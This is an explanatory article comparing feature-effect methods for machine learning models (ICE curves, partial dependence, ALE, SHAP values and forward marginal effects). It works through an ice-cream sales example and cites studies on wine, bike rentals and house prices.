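# Comparing feature-effect methods for machine learning: ICE, partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and marginal effects

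## Feature effects and a worked example

A feature-effect method describes how the inputs of a trained machine learning model affect its predictions. Neural networks, random forests and boosted trees often predict better than older statistical models, but nobody can tell from their internals what a given input does. A single prediction of a neural network may involve millions of multiplications. Feature-effect methods instead feed the model altered inputs and summarise the resulting predictions. The best known are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, partial dependence (PD), accumulated local effects (ALE), SHAP values and marginal effects. These methods can return different numbers for the same prediction, all of them correct, because some report the level of a prediction, some its difference from an average, and some the change that follows when an input changes.

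### The prediction function

A model's input variables are its features, and an observation is one row of data with a value for every feature. Training on many observations produces the prediction function f, a fixed rule that turns feature values into a predicted number. For instance, a model of flat rents might take floor area x1 and distance from the centre x2 and return a predicted monthly rent f(x1, x2).

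Methods that only need to evaluate f work for every kind of model and are called model-agnostic. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025) describes the four steps they share: sample data, intervene on it (for example, by overwriting a feature's values), get the predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results.

Feature effects describe the model f, and they describe the process that produced the data only as far as f matches it. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) show this with simulated data in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*. They used a true relationship that was a straight line over half of the feature's range and a wave over the other half. They added random noise and trained a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, on the result. The model's predictions curved even where the true relationship was straight, and so did the computed effects.

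### The coefficient of a linear model

For one family of models nobody needs a special method. A linear model has the prediction function

f(x) = θ0 + θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 + … + θp·xp,

where each coefficient θj is a number that training has fixed. Suppose that feature xj rises by a step h while all other features keep their values. Subtracting the old prediction from the new one cancels every term except the one that contains xj, and h·θj remains. This is the rule in Interpretable Machine Learning's *Marginal Effects*, slides from a lecture course at LMU Munich, with h = 1 as the default reading: one more unit of xj changes the prediction by θj. If the coefficient of floor area in the rent model is 12, one more square metre adds 12 to the predicted rent and ten more add 120.

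Scholbeck and colleagues call such coefficients the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect. The coefficient of 12 applies to small and large flats, in the centre or at the edge of town, and multiplying it by the size of any change in the feature gives the effect of that change. Once the model is trained, the coefficient does not depend on which flats are in the data set. The local effect for one flat is therefore the same as the global effect for all flats.

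All of this depends on the shape of f. In *GLM, GAM and more*, another chapter of his book, Molnar lists three assumptions of the classical linear model: the outcome follows a Gaussian distribution given the features, the features do not interact, and the relationships between the features and the outcome are linear. Real data usually violate these assumptions, and once the model is changed to handle this, the coefficient no longer has its simple meaning.

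When the prediction function is curved, the effect of one more unit depends on where the observation starts. If f(x) = x², a step from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the prediction and a step from 5 to 6 adds 11. The coefficient of x² is 1, which equals neither change. Doubling the step also no longer doubles the change.

An interaction makes the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Dimensions of Interpretability*, from the same course, gives the example f(x) = x1 + x2 + x1·x2. One more unit of x1 adds 1 + x2 to the prediction, which is 3 when x2 = 2 and 10 when x2 = 9. The coefficient of x1 alone is 1, which equals this effect only when x2 = 0. The slides also show x1 + x2 + log(x1·x2), which contains a product but no interaction, because the logarithm splits into log x1 + log x2. Each feature therefore has a nonlinear effect that doesn't depend on the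 other.

The case that catches most people out is a model with straight-line terms and a transformed output. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, computes a weighted sum of the features and then squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ0 + θ1·x1 + … + θp·xp))).

The weighted sum is on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In the example from UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression*, a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A coefficient of 1 means that one more unit of the feature adds 1 to the log-odds for every observation, just as in a linear model. But the output is a probability, and *Are logistic models really interpretable* starts from this mismatch of units. With this coefficient,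 one more unit takes an observation with log-odds of 0 from a probability of 50% to about 73%, a rise of 23 percentage points. An observation with log-odds of 3 goes from about 95% to 98%, a rise of only 3 points. The starting log-odds depend on all the features, so every feature's effect on the probability depends on the values of all the others, although the formula contains no product term. The coefficient still gives the direction of the effect on the probability, but it does not give the size on its own.

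A random forest or a neural network has all these complications at once and offers no coefficient to misread in the first place.

### Effect and importance

Scholbeck and colleagues define a feature effect as the direction and magnitude of a change in the predicted outcome due to a change in feature values. Feature importance measures how relevant a feature is to the model, usually as a score that allows ranking, without giving a direction. A common version, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among the observations and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A high score for floor area would show that the rent model relies on it, but not whether larger flats cost more. In a linear model, the coefficient corresponds to the effect, and the t-statistic or p-value used to test whether the coefficient differs from zero corresponds to importance.

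A large effect tends to go with high importance, but importance has several meanings, and a feature can be important in one sense and not in another. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these meanings by what would make a feature irrelevant: f never changes when the feature changes, the feature has no statistical association with the outcome, leaving it out does not reduce predictive accuracy, or intervening on it in the real world would change nothing. In one of their examples, the outcome equals 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ. Either coin alone carries no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so whether a coin is important depends on which meaning is used.

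A feature-effect method changes an input of f and measures how the output of f changes. It is a further, causal claim that intervening on the feature in the real world would change the outcome in the same way, and that claim needs support from outside the model.

### Local, regional and global explanations

When a feature's effect differs between observations, it matters which observations an explanation covers. A local explanation describes the effect for one observation, a regional explanation for a subgroup, and a global explanation for the whole data set, usually as an average.

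An average can hide an effect that is strong for every observation. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) construct a model with the prediction function f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, in which x2 is −1 for half of the observations and +1 for the other half. One more unit of x1 raises the prediction by 3 where x2 = 1 and lowers it by 3 where x2 = −1, so the average effect is zero even though no single observation has an effect of zero. Splitting the data by x2 yields two regions, and within each of them x1 has a constant effect, as in a linear model.

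Something similar happens with real data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a support vector machine on tasters' scores for 4,898 Portuguese white wines and found that raising a wine's pH by 0.3 hardly changed its predicted score on average. They then used an algorithm to find the single split of the data that best separated wines with different effects, and the result was a split by alcohol content. For wines with at most 11.4% alcohol the predicted score rose by 0.12 on average, and for stronger wines it fell by 0.39. The algorithm produced the same split in all 500 repetitions on random subsets of the data, so the two groups are unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

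Herbinger, in a thesis, calls the distortion "aggregation bias" and attributes it mostly to interactions and to predictions in areas without data. Regional explanations are a compromise that helps when the observations fall into a few groups and effects are similar within each group. This is the case in the bicycle-rental data of the LMU slides, where demand peaks in the morning and evening on working days and in the late morning on other days. For a given model, such groups may not exist, or an algorithm may fail to find them.

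### Averaging over the other features

Describing the effect of x1 alone requires some way of handling x2. Most methods average over x2, and the two common ways of doing so agree only under conditions that real data rarely meet.

Averaging over the marginal distribution lets x2 take all the values it has in the data, in their usual proportions, whatever the value of x1. The result at x1 is E[f(x1, X2)], where E is the average and a capital letter marks a feature that varies. One estimates this by replacing the first feature of every observation with x1, keeping the observation's own x2, and averaging the predictions. Averaging over the conditional distribution lets x2 take only the values that occur together with x1, which gives E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = x1]. One estimates this by averaging the predictions for observations whose first feature is already close to x1.

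(The vocabulary is treacherous. "Marginal" here refers to the distribution of x2 taken by itself and has no connection with marginal effects, and the graphs that statisticians call marginal plots often use the conditional distribution.)

The chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, from the online book *Explanatory Model Analysis*, gives an example with two features. The model is f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)·x2, where x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x2 always equals x1. Conditional averaging at x1 = z uses only x2 = z, so it gives (z + 1)·z, which is 0 at z = 0 and 2 at z = 1. Marginal averaging uses all values of x2, whose mean is 0, so it gives (z + 1)·0 = 0 at every z, a flat curve.

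Each kind of averaging has its own weakness. Marginal averaging can require extrapolation, which Apley (2016) illustrates in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* with 200 observations scattered tightly around the line x2 = x1. Averaging over the marginal distribution at x1 = 0.3 requires evaluating f at points such as (0.3, 0.9), far from any of the data. A flexible model such as a regression tree cannot be expected to extrapolate reliably to such points, because it had no training data near them.

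Conditional averaging stays near the data but mixes the effects of correlated features. In a linear model f = β1·x1 + β2·x2 with normally distributed features, marginal averaging gives x1 the effect β1·(x1 − μ1), where μ1 is the mean of x1. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that conditional averaging adds the term β2·(σ12/σ1²)·(x1 − μ1), where σ12 is the covariance of the two features and σ1² is the variance of x1. If β1 is zero, the model does not use x1, but the added term remains, so x1 appears to have an effect that belongs entirely to x2. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the effect of a variable the analyst left out is attributed to one that was included.

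Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two averages coincide when the features are independent. Restricting the data to a region can also make them coincide. In the model of Herbinger and colleagues, x4 tends to be high where x3 = 1 and low where x3 = −1, so conditional averaging attributes part of the effect of x3 to x4. Among observations with x3 = 1, that dependence disappears and the two averages agree.

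When features are dependent, marginal and conditional averages can differ widely. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance measures based on the two often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, which it says is usually the case. The choice between them depends on the question. Marginal averaging isolates how f uses x1 but includes unlikely inputs, while conditional averaging gives the expected prediction given the value of x1, whichever feature is responsible.

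### The ice-cream seller's model

An ice-cream seller uses a model to predict how many boxes the shop will sell in a day. The features are x1, the hours of sunshine, and x2, the number of events nearby, and the prediction function is

f(x1, x2) = x1² + 2·x1·x2.

The data consist of four days.

| Day | Hours of sunshine, x1 | Events nearby, x2 | Predicted boxes, f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
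| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The mean prediction is (0 + 1 + 8 + 15)/4 = 6 boxes. The calculations that follow all explain the model's prediction for day B, which has one hour of sunshine and no event, written (1, 0). The model predicts one box for that day.

The function is small but has two common complications. The squared term makes the effect of sunshine nonlinear, and the product term makes the two features interact, so an event adds no sales on a day without sun and adds more as sunshine increases. The two terms have coefficients 1 and 2, but neither is the number of extra boxes sold for one more hour of sunshine.

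Sunshine and events are also positively correlated in these data, at about 0.89, because the two duller days had no event and the two sunnier days had one each. At one hour of sunshine, marginal averaging would give half of its weight to (1, 1), a combination the seller has never seen, while conditional averaging would use only day B. The explicit formula for f can still be evaluated at (1, 1), but a flexible model trained on four such days would have had no data there to learn from.

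## Deciding whether the question asks for a level, a gap or a change

If the ice-cream seller asks how sunshine affects sales, the answer could be the number of boxes the model predicts for a sunny day, the number of extra boxes it predicts for one more hour of sun, or how much dull weather contributes to a forecast of poor sales. Social scientists use the term "estimand" for the quantity an analysis aims to find. *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to define the estimand as carefully as they estimate it, and in terms that exist outside any statistical model. The last requirement is too strict for feature effects, because a question about a trained model may be only about the model, but the rest of the advice applies.

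### Five choices that make a question precise

The seller has to decide what kind of number the answer should be, where the comparison starts, how large a change to consider, which days the answer covers, and whether it describes the model or the shop's real sales.

The number can be a level, a gap or a change. A level is a predicted value itself. A gap is the difference between a prediction, or an effect curve, and an average. A change is the difference between the predictions for one observation before and after someone alters its feature values. For day B, the seller could ask:

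- Level: how many boxes does the model predict for day B if it has two hours of sunshine and still no event?
- Gap: how much of the difference between day B's prediction and the average prediction for the four days comes from day B's hours of sunshine?
- Change: how many more boxes does the model predict for day B if sunshine rises from one hour to two and the number of events stays at zero?

The starting point matters because an extra hour of sun adds fewer boxes to a dull day than to a sunny one. The seller could start from day B, from an invented day, or from the average day, which has 1.5 hours of sunshine and half an event. In Scholbeck and colleagues' medical examples, a doctor might want the effect of age on disease risk for a patient of average age and weight, or for one whose age and weight the doctor specifies.

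In a question about a gap, the starting point is whatever the prediction is compared with. *Do not explain without context*, a 2021 paper on choosing the starting point, compares one loan applicant's prediction with those for all applicants, for those who defaulted and for those who repaid, and the SHAP values differ each time. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) therefore recommends choosing the comparison data to suit the question. The usual comparison, the average prediction, may not match the prediction for any real case. In the seller example, the average is six boxes, but none of the four days has a prediction of six.

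Only questions about a change require the size of the change. For example, the seller must specify whether sunshine rises by half an hour or by two hours. A question about a level requires the feature value of interest, while the observation and the comparison data fully define a question about a gap.

The answer can cover day B alone, the days without an event, or all four days. Averages over groups are easier to report, but opposite effects can cancel out, as they did for the white wines. The marginaleffects chapter *Conceptual framework*, part of an online book on interpreting models, lists five questions. Three of them (which quantity, at which feature values, aggregated how) largely overlap with the choices described here. The other two concern the uncertainty of the estimate and the hypothesis to test, which matter when the analyst wants to generalise from a sample.

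Even a precise question leaves open some choices about how to calculate the answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists five for methods that, like SHAP, split a prediction into contributions from the features, including the choice of reference input and of the distribution that supplies the altered inputs. The paper cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is expected when methods compute different quantities, and the paper recommends that studies report all five choices so that readers can tell when they do.

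### The division into levels and changes

Scholbeck and colleagues divide methods by whether they explain levels of the prediction or changes in it. Most explain levels, but forward marginal effects (FMEs) give the exact change in prediction when an observation's features move by chosen steps. In *fmeffects*, a paper describing a software package for computing FMEs, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) list ICE, PD, ALE and Shapley values among the methods that explain levels, and they place LIME closer to the FME. LIME fits a simple model, usually linear, to the predictions around one observation, and that model's coefficients are rates of change.

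The distinction between a level, a gap and a change fits ICE and PD well. An ICE curve shows the predictions for one observation as a feature varies, and PD averages these curves over all observations. SLDS-LMU's *Comparison of ALE and PDP* describes a point on a PD curve as the expected prediction for that feature value, which is a level.

But an ICE curve also shows how the prediction changes for any change in its feature. Subtracting the curve's height at the observed value from its height at another value gives the FME for that step, as Löwe and colleagues show. The seller can therefore use the sunshine curve for day B to answer both the level question and the change question. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced ICE along with two variants computed from the same predictions. The centred version subtracts each curve's value at a common base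 point, so that the heights show changes from that point. The derivative version plots the curves' slopes.

The difference between two points on a partial dependence (PD) curve is the average change in prediction when every observation moves from one common value of the feature to another, whereas an average forward marginal effect (FME) lets each observation start from its own value. Löwe and colleagues note that the two agree only if the prediction function is linear in the feature.

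ALE is harder to classify because it starts from changes and ends with a gap. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes how ALE divides the feature's range into intervals, averages the differences in prediction within each one, and adds up those averages along the feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning* explains that the last step subtracts the curve's average, so a height of zero means an average effect.

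You can therefore read either the slope or the height of the finished curve. The software company Seldon does both in its documentation, using a model of house prices. The slope shows that an additional $10,000 of median income adds about $44,760 to the predicted value. The height shows how far the effect of income is from its average, which is about $100,000 above at an income of $60,000 and about zero at $40,000. Reading that zero as a change would lead to the wrong conclusion that income makes no difference at $40,000, when the next $10,000 adds as much there as anywhere else.

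*Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) describes a curve height of −0.012 as a prediction 0.012 below the average level. This is also a gap, but the wording is imprecise because the curve shows only one feature's effect. An observation's other features can still put its prediction far above or below the average.

SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the mean prediction among the features. In a bike-rental example from Interpretable Machine Learning, the model predicts 2,573 rentals for one day, against a mean of 4,515. Humidity contributes +34, temperature −1,654 and wind speed −322, which add up to the whole difference of −1,942.

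A feature's share of a gap can have the opposite sign to the change in the prediction when that feature is raised. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example with the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where the single feature x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 receives a prediction of 2, so the SHAP value of x is 2. No other value of x gives a prediction this high, so changing x in either direction lowers it. The person might still expect to gain by raising x further, because the SHAP value is positive and x is above its mean.

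### Three kinds of output

ALE and SHAP fit better into a separate class because they measure gaps, which behave differently from both levels and changes. Adding 100 boxes to every prediction of the seller's model would raise the predicted level for day B by 100, but it would not affect day B's gap to the average or the change from an extra hour of sun. Adding a week of hot days to the data, with the model left as it is, would raise the average prediction and put day B further below it, but day B's predicted level and the change from an extra hour would stay the same.

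| Method | Number returned | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | The prediction for one observation at a chosen feature value | Level |
| PD | The average of such predictions over all observations | Level |
| ALE | The height of the effect curve relative to its average | Gap |
| SHAP | One feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction | Gap |
| FME | The difference between the predictions before and after a step | Change |

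If explaining a level means accounting for a predicted value, Löwe and colleagues have classified both SHAP and ALE correctly. SHAP values plus the average prediction add up to the prediction itself. ALE can also be put back on the scale of predictions, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes plots that do this by adding the average prediction to the curve. However, it is a mistake to read the numbers that the methods return as levels.

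The marginaleffects package divides the questions differently, into predictions, comparisons between two predictions, and slopes. This scheme separates the change over a finite step from the rate of change at a point, which matters when the function is curved, but it has no obvious place for a share of a gap. A slope can be grouped with the changes, but it has to be multiplied by a step to be expressed as a number of boxes.

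*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) starts from what users want to know. Its table for designers assigns SHAP and LIME to "why" questions, and PD and ALE to "what if" questions, which concern how a prediction changes. PD and ALE can still be described as level methods, because a user can work out a change by comparing two points on a curve, whatever its vertical axis shows. The table sorts methods by what people can infer from a plot, which is often more than the plot displays directly.

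### The clinician's two questions

A question about a change is best answered with a method that takes the change as its input. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack from blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, age and other features. A clinician asks how the predicted risk changes if the patient's systolic blood pressure rises by 10 mmHg, and then if LDL cholesterol also rises by 15 mg/dL.

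To answer the first question with an ICE plot, the clinician finds the patient's current blood pressure on the curve and estimates how much the curve's height changes 10 mmHg to the right. The second question also changes cholesterol, so it requires a surface or heat map over both features, and a third feature would make the plot unworkable. The FME takes two predictions however many features change. It is a rise of 3 percentage points for the first question and 4.1 for the second. The extra 1.1 points are the effect of the cholesterol change once blood pressure is already higher, which may differ from the effect of changing cholesterol alone because the two features may interact.

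For a single feature, the advantage of a marginal effect over an ICE curve is mostly convenience. The two predictions it compares lie on the curve, and software could print their difference. The curve also helps a clinician who doesn't yet know which increase to ask about, because it shows where the predicted risk begins to climb. A SHAP value for blood pressure compares the patient with the background data, so it would show neither where the predicted risk begins to climb nor how much it changes with a 10 mmHg increase.

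### Counterfactual explanations

Some questions start from a wanted prediction and ask what change in the features would produce it. For example, a refused loan applicant may ask what would have to be different for the model to approve the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives feature values that would produce the wanted prediction, usually with the smallest possible change. Löwe and colleagues call this the reverse of the FME, which starts from a change in the features and returns the difference in prediction. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a catalogue of questions that users ask about AI systems, lists this type of question as "how to be that".

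When more than one feature can change, "smallest" needs a definition, because the model does not determine how many hours of sunshine one event is worth. Suppose the seller wants to know what would raise the prediction for day B to eight boxes. With no event, x1² = 8 requires about 2.83 hours of sunshine, an increase of 1.83. With one event, two hours are enough, an increase of one hour and one event. The first alteration is smaller if size is the sum of the changes (1.83 against 2), but the second is smaller if size is the straight-line distance (1.41 against 1.83).

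The seller also cannot control the sunshine. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a stricter version of the task, called actionable recourse, which considers changes only to features that a person can change. At one hour of sunshine, the model predicts seven boxes for three events and nine for four, so the seller would need at least four events. The prediction of nine boxes is an extrapolation, because none of the four days had more than one event.

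According to *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a single counterfactual explanation shows which features to modify but does not rank them, whereas SHAP gives every feature a score.

### Effects in the model and effects in the world

The bike-rental data show why an effect in the model need not be causal. Löwe and colleagues trained a random forest on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and found that lowering humidity by 10 percentage points considerably raised the predicted number of rentals. They do not conclude that drier air causes more people to ride. Temperature influences both humidity and whether people want to ride, so it is a confounder, a common cause that can make two things move together even if neither affects the other.

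Temperature is also a feature of this model, and the calculation holds it fixed while humidity falls. This removes confounding by temperature only if the forest has correctly separated the effects of temperature and humidity, which good predictions do not guarantee. It does not remove confounding by common causes missing from the data. Löwe and colleagues mention two further obstacles. The outcome may influence the feature, or the feature may act through another one. For example, sunshine may increase ice cream sales partly by raising the temperature. In a model that also contained temperature, the estimated effect of an extra hour of sun at a fixed temperature would leave that part out.

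*FADO* (2026) uses five small simulated systems with known causes to show that predictive and causal effects can differ. It calls a feature predictive if its SHAP-based importance is high, and causal if intervening on it changes the outcome. High SHAP-based importance shows that a model uses a feature, but deciding which features are worth intervening on requires knowing which are causal.

An effect that isn't causal can still be useful. The rental company can use the model to decide how many bikes to provide, as long as the predictions are accurate for that day's weather. The ice-cream seller can likewise stock up for a sunny day without knowing why sales are higher in the sun. But before paying for a street festival to raise sales, the seller needs to know whether festivals cause higher sales. If organisers hold their events in the holidays, when more people are in town anyway, the model's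 estimated effect of events may include sales that are due to the holidays. The seller could test whether events raise sales by holding them on days picked at random.

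## How ICE and partial dependence trace predictions over a feature's range

To see how the model uses sunshine, the ice-cream seller can take a day from the data, type in other amounts of sunshine and write down the predictions. Plotted against sunshine, these predictions form that day's ICE curve. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves for all the days.

### The procedure

For a feature xj and a data set of n observations, the steps are:

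1. Choose a grid of m values that covers the range of xj.
2. Take one observation and overwrite its value of xj with the first grid value, leaving its other features alone.
3. Compute the prediction for the altered observation, and do the same for the remaining grid values.
4. Plot the m predictions against the grid values and join them. This is the observation's ICE curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other observation.
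6. At each grid value, average the heights of the n curves. This is the PD curve.

In symbols, for a grid value v,

ICEi(v) = f(v, xi,−j)

PD(v) = (1/n)·(ICE1(v) + ICE2(v) + … + ICEn(v)),

where xi,−j stands for the values of observation i on all features except xj.

Computing ICE curves for n observations at m grid values takes n·m evaluations of f, and averaging them to get the partial dependence curve takes no further evaluations. Goldstein and colleagues use every observed value of the feature as a grid value, so their algorithm takes n² evaluations, or 25 million for a data set of 5,000 wines. A grid of 20 values would reduce that to 100,000.

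*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) lists equally spaced values, quantiles and randomly selected observed values as common choices of grid. Quantiles put most of the grid points where most of the observations are, which leaves the points at the ends of the range widely spaced. The plot usually joins neighbouring points with a straight line, so a sudden jump in the prediction between two points looks like a slope.

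ICE curves have other names. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, mentions "ceteris paribus profiles" and "what-if plots". *midr* (2025), a paper on interpretation software, calls a single curve a "ceteris paribus curve" and a graph of many curves an "ICE plot".

### The seller's curves

With a grid of 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours, the four days need 16 evaluations but produce only two different curves. Days A and B differ only in sunshine, which the procedure overwrites, and so do days C and D.

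| Hours of sunshine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE for days A and B (no event) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| ICE for days C and D (one event) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| PD | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The seller can use day B's curve to answer the question about a level. With two hours of sunshine and still no event, the model predicts four boxes. The PD value of six is the average prediction if all four days had two hours of sunshine.

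From one hour to two, day B's curve rises by 3 and the PD curve by 4. The PD curve rises more because averaging replaces x2 in the term 2·x1·x2 with its mean of 0.5, which makes the curve x1² + x1. (Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, give the same result for the similar function x1² + x1·x2, whose PD curve is x1² plus x1 times the mean of x2.) The PD curve therefore describes a day with half an event, which adds one box for every extra hour of sunshine. Day B has no event, so it does not get that box. The rise of 4 is the average of a rise of 3 on the two days without an event and a rise of 5 on the two days with one, and the model doesn't predict it for any of the four days.

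The PD curve isn't a forecast for a typical day either. Its values at the four days' actual hours of sunshine average 5 boxes, but the mean prediction is 6. The difference arises because the PD curve includes combinations the seller has never seen, such as three hours of sunshine with no event.

Grömping works through a model in which the slope is easy to follow:

f(x1, x2) = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2,

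where x1 has a mean of 10. The ICE curve for x2 is a straight line with slope −0.5 + 0.1·x1, which is 0.9 for an observation with x1 = 14 and −0.1 for one with x1 = 4. The PD curve has the average slope, 0.5. Grömping also considers a linear model for the same data that wrongly leaves out the product term, and its PD curve is the same line. A PD curve alone therefore cannot tell you whether a model contains an interaction.

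### Friedman's definition

Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that presented gradient boosting, a method of building a model from many small decision trees. A model with many features is impossible to draw, because a graph can show a function of only one or two. If you fix all the other features at particular values, the prediction becomes a function of the chosen feature alone, but the form of that function generally depends on the values you fixed. Friedman proposed to average over the other features, in their marginal distribution, and regarded the average as a useful summary as long as this dependence is not too strong. The definition is

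PD(v) = E[f(v, X−j)],

and the average over the n observations is an estimate of it.

Friedman names two cases in which the PD curve fully describes the feature's effect. In the additive case, f is the sum of a function g of the chosen feature and a function h of the others, so the ICE curves are all copies of g at different heights. In the multiplicative case, f is the product of g and h, so each ICE curve is g multiplied by a constant.

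In the multiplicative case, the PD curve is g times the average of h, as Liu and Hiabu (2026) note in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*. But if h is positive for some observations and negative for others, that average can be zero, and the PD curve is then flat whatever the shape of g. Liu and Hiabu propose a model built from products of factors that are always positive, so this cannot happen within a single product.

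The seller's function fits neither case. The gap between the two curves grows from 2 boxes at one hour of sunshine to 6 at three hours, so the curve for days with an event isn't a shifted copy of the other. It isn't a stretched copy either, because it is three times as high as the other at one hour but less than twice as high at three.

Friedman also suggested drawing the curves of a few randomly selected observations and comparing them with the average. Goldstein and colleagues turned this check into a separate method by drawing the curves of all observations.

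### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose the seller has a second model, for bottles of lemonade, with the prediction function

g(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 − 4·x1·x2.

On days without an event, predicted sales rise by two bottles with each hour of sunshine, from 10 at zero hours to 16 at three. On days with an event, they fall by two bottles an hour, from 10 to 4, perhaps because the organisers hand out free drinks when it is hot. The PD curve is flat at 10 bottles, so someone who sees only that curve would conclude that sunshine has no effect on the predictions, although it changes them on all four days.

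The same thing happens with trained models. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + noise where x3 is negative,
y = 0.2·x1 + 5·x2 + noise where x3 is zero or positive,

with all three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. They trained a boosted tree model on the data and plotted its PD curve for x2, which was almost flat. The ICE curves for x2 formed two groups of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

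Flat PD curves also distort importance scores computed from them. For example, the standard deviation of the PD curve's heights is zero for sunshine in the lemonade model. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) instead take the standard deviation of each ICE curve and average the results, which gives about 2.6 bottles for sunshine. They prove that the PD-based score can't exceed theirs when the function is additive or multiplicative. Their score measures only importance, so the seller could not tell from it that the effect goes in both directions.

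### Centred and derivative plots

When predictions differ a lot between observations, the ICE curves lie far apart or on top of one another, and differences in shape are hard to see. Centred ICE plots remove the differences in height:

centred ICEi(v) = ICEi(v) − ICEi(x*).

Here x* is the common base point, where all curves now pass through zero. Goldstein and colleagues find the plots easiest to read when x* is the smallest or largest observed value. If x* is the smallest, the right-hand end of each curve shows the total effect of moving that observation through the feature's whole range. Palar and colleagues centre at the feature's mean instead.

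Both of the seller's ice-cream curves start at zero, so centring them at zero hours changes nothing. Centred at one hour, the curve for days without an event has heights of −1, 0, 3 and 8, and the seller can read day B's three extra boxes directly from it. If the model also predicted 20 additional boxes for every event, whatever the weather, the ordinary curves would be at least 20 boxes apart, but the centred ones would not change.

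Goldstein and colleagues applied this to a random forest predicting home prices in Boston's census tracts. The PD curve for home age was largely flat. In the centred plot, greater age raised the prediction for some tracts and lowered it for others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. They then coloured the curves by number of rooms. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the rest.

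In a derivative ICE plot, the seller would see the slopes of the ice-cream curves, 2·x1 + 2·x2, which are 0, 2, 4 and 6 boxes per hour without an event and 2, 4, 6 and 8 with one. Both lines rise because the effect of sunshine is curved. The constant gap of 2 between them comes from the interaction. If sunshine did not interact with anything, the two lines would coincide, even if its effect were curved.

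Derivative plots also show where in a feature's range an interaction acts. In the simulated data above, only the sign of x3 matters. The slopes of the ICE curves for x3 differed widely between −0.025 and 0.025 and hardly at all elsewhere, so the plot located the switch at zero quite precisely. Goldstein and colleagues add a panel showing the standard deviation of the slopes at each value, which peaks where the interaction acts. Slopes need care with tree-based models, whose predictions are flat between jumps. Goldstein and colleagues' algorithm smooths each curve before computing its slopes, so the result depends partly on the smoothing.

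Whether ICE curves are parallel also depends on the scale on which the predictions are plotted. A logistic regression without product terms has parallel ICE curves for the log-odds, but its curves for the probability flatten out near 0 and 1 and are not parallel. Curves that aren't parallel indicate an interaction on the plotted scale, but the interaction may disappear on another scale.

### pH and alcohol in white wine

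Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines to predict tasters' scores from 11 chemical measurements. The PD curve for pH rose, which suggests that less acidic wines get better scores. The centred ICE curves mostly agreed for high-alcohol wines, but for many low-alcohol wines the predicted score first fell as pH increased from low values, then rose. Between the lowest and highest pH, predicted scores changed by up to roughly 40% of the range of actual scores, so the disagreement was not minor. The derivative plot showed that most of the disagreement was at low pH.

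Each curve had a dot at the wine's actual pH, and there were no dots where the curves of the weaker wines turned upwards. Goldstein and colleagues therefore treat the upturn as extrapolation, probably driven by the trend among the stronger wines.

Goldstein and colleagues warn that neural networks are highly sensitive to their settings and offer the wine plots only as examples of what such a model can produce.

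They also devised a test of whether such a pattern could arise without any interaction in the data. For the wines, they fit a model in which pH doesn't interact with the other features, and reshuffle the signs of its errors to create 19 artificial data sets. They train a neural network on each, draw the same kind of ICE plot, and hide the real plot among these 19. If a viewer picks out the real plot, this is evidence of an interaction at the 5% level, because a random guess succeeds one time in 20.

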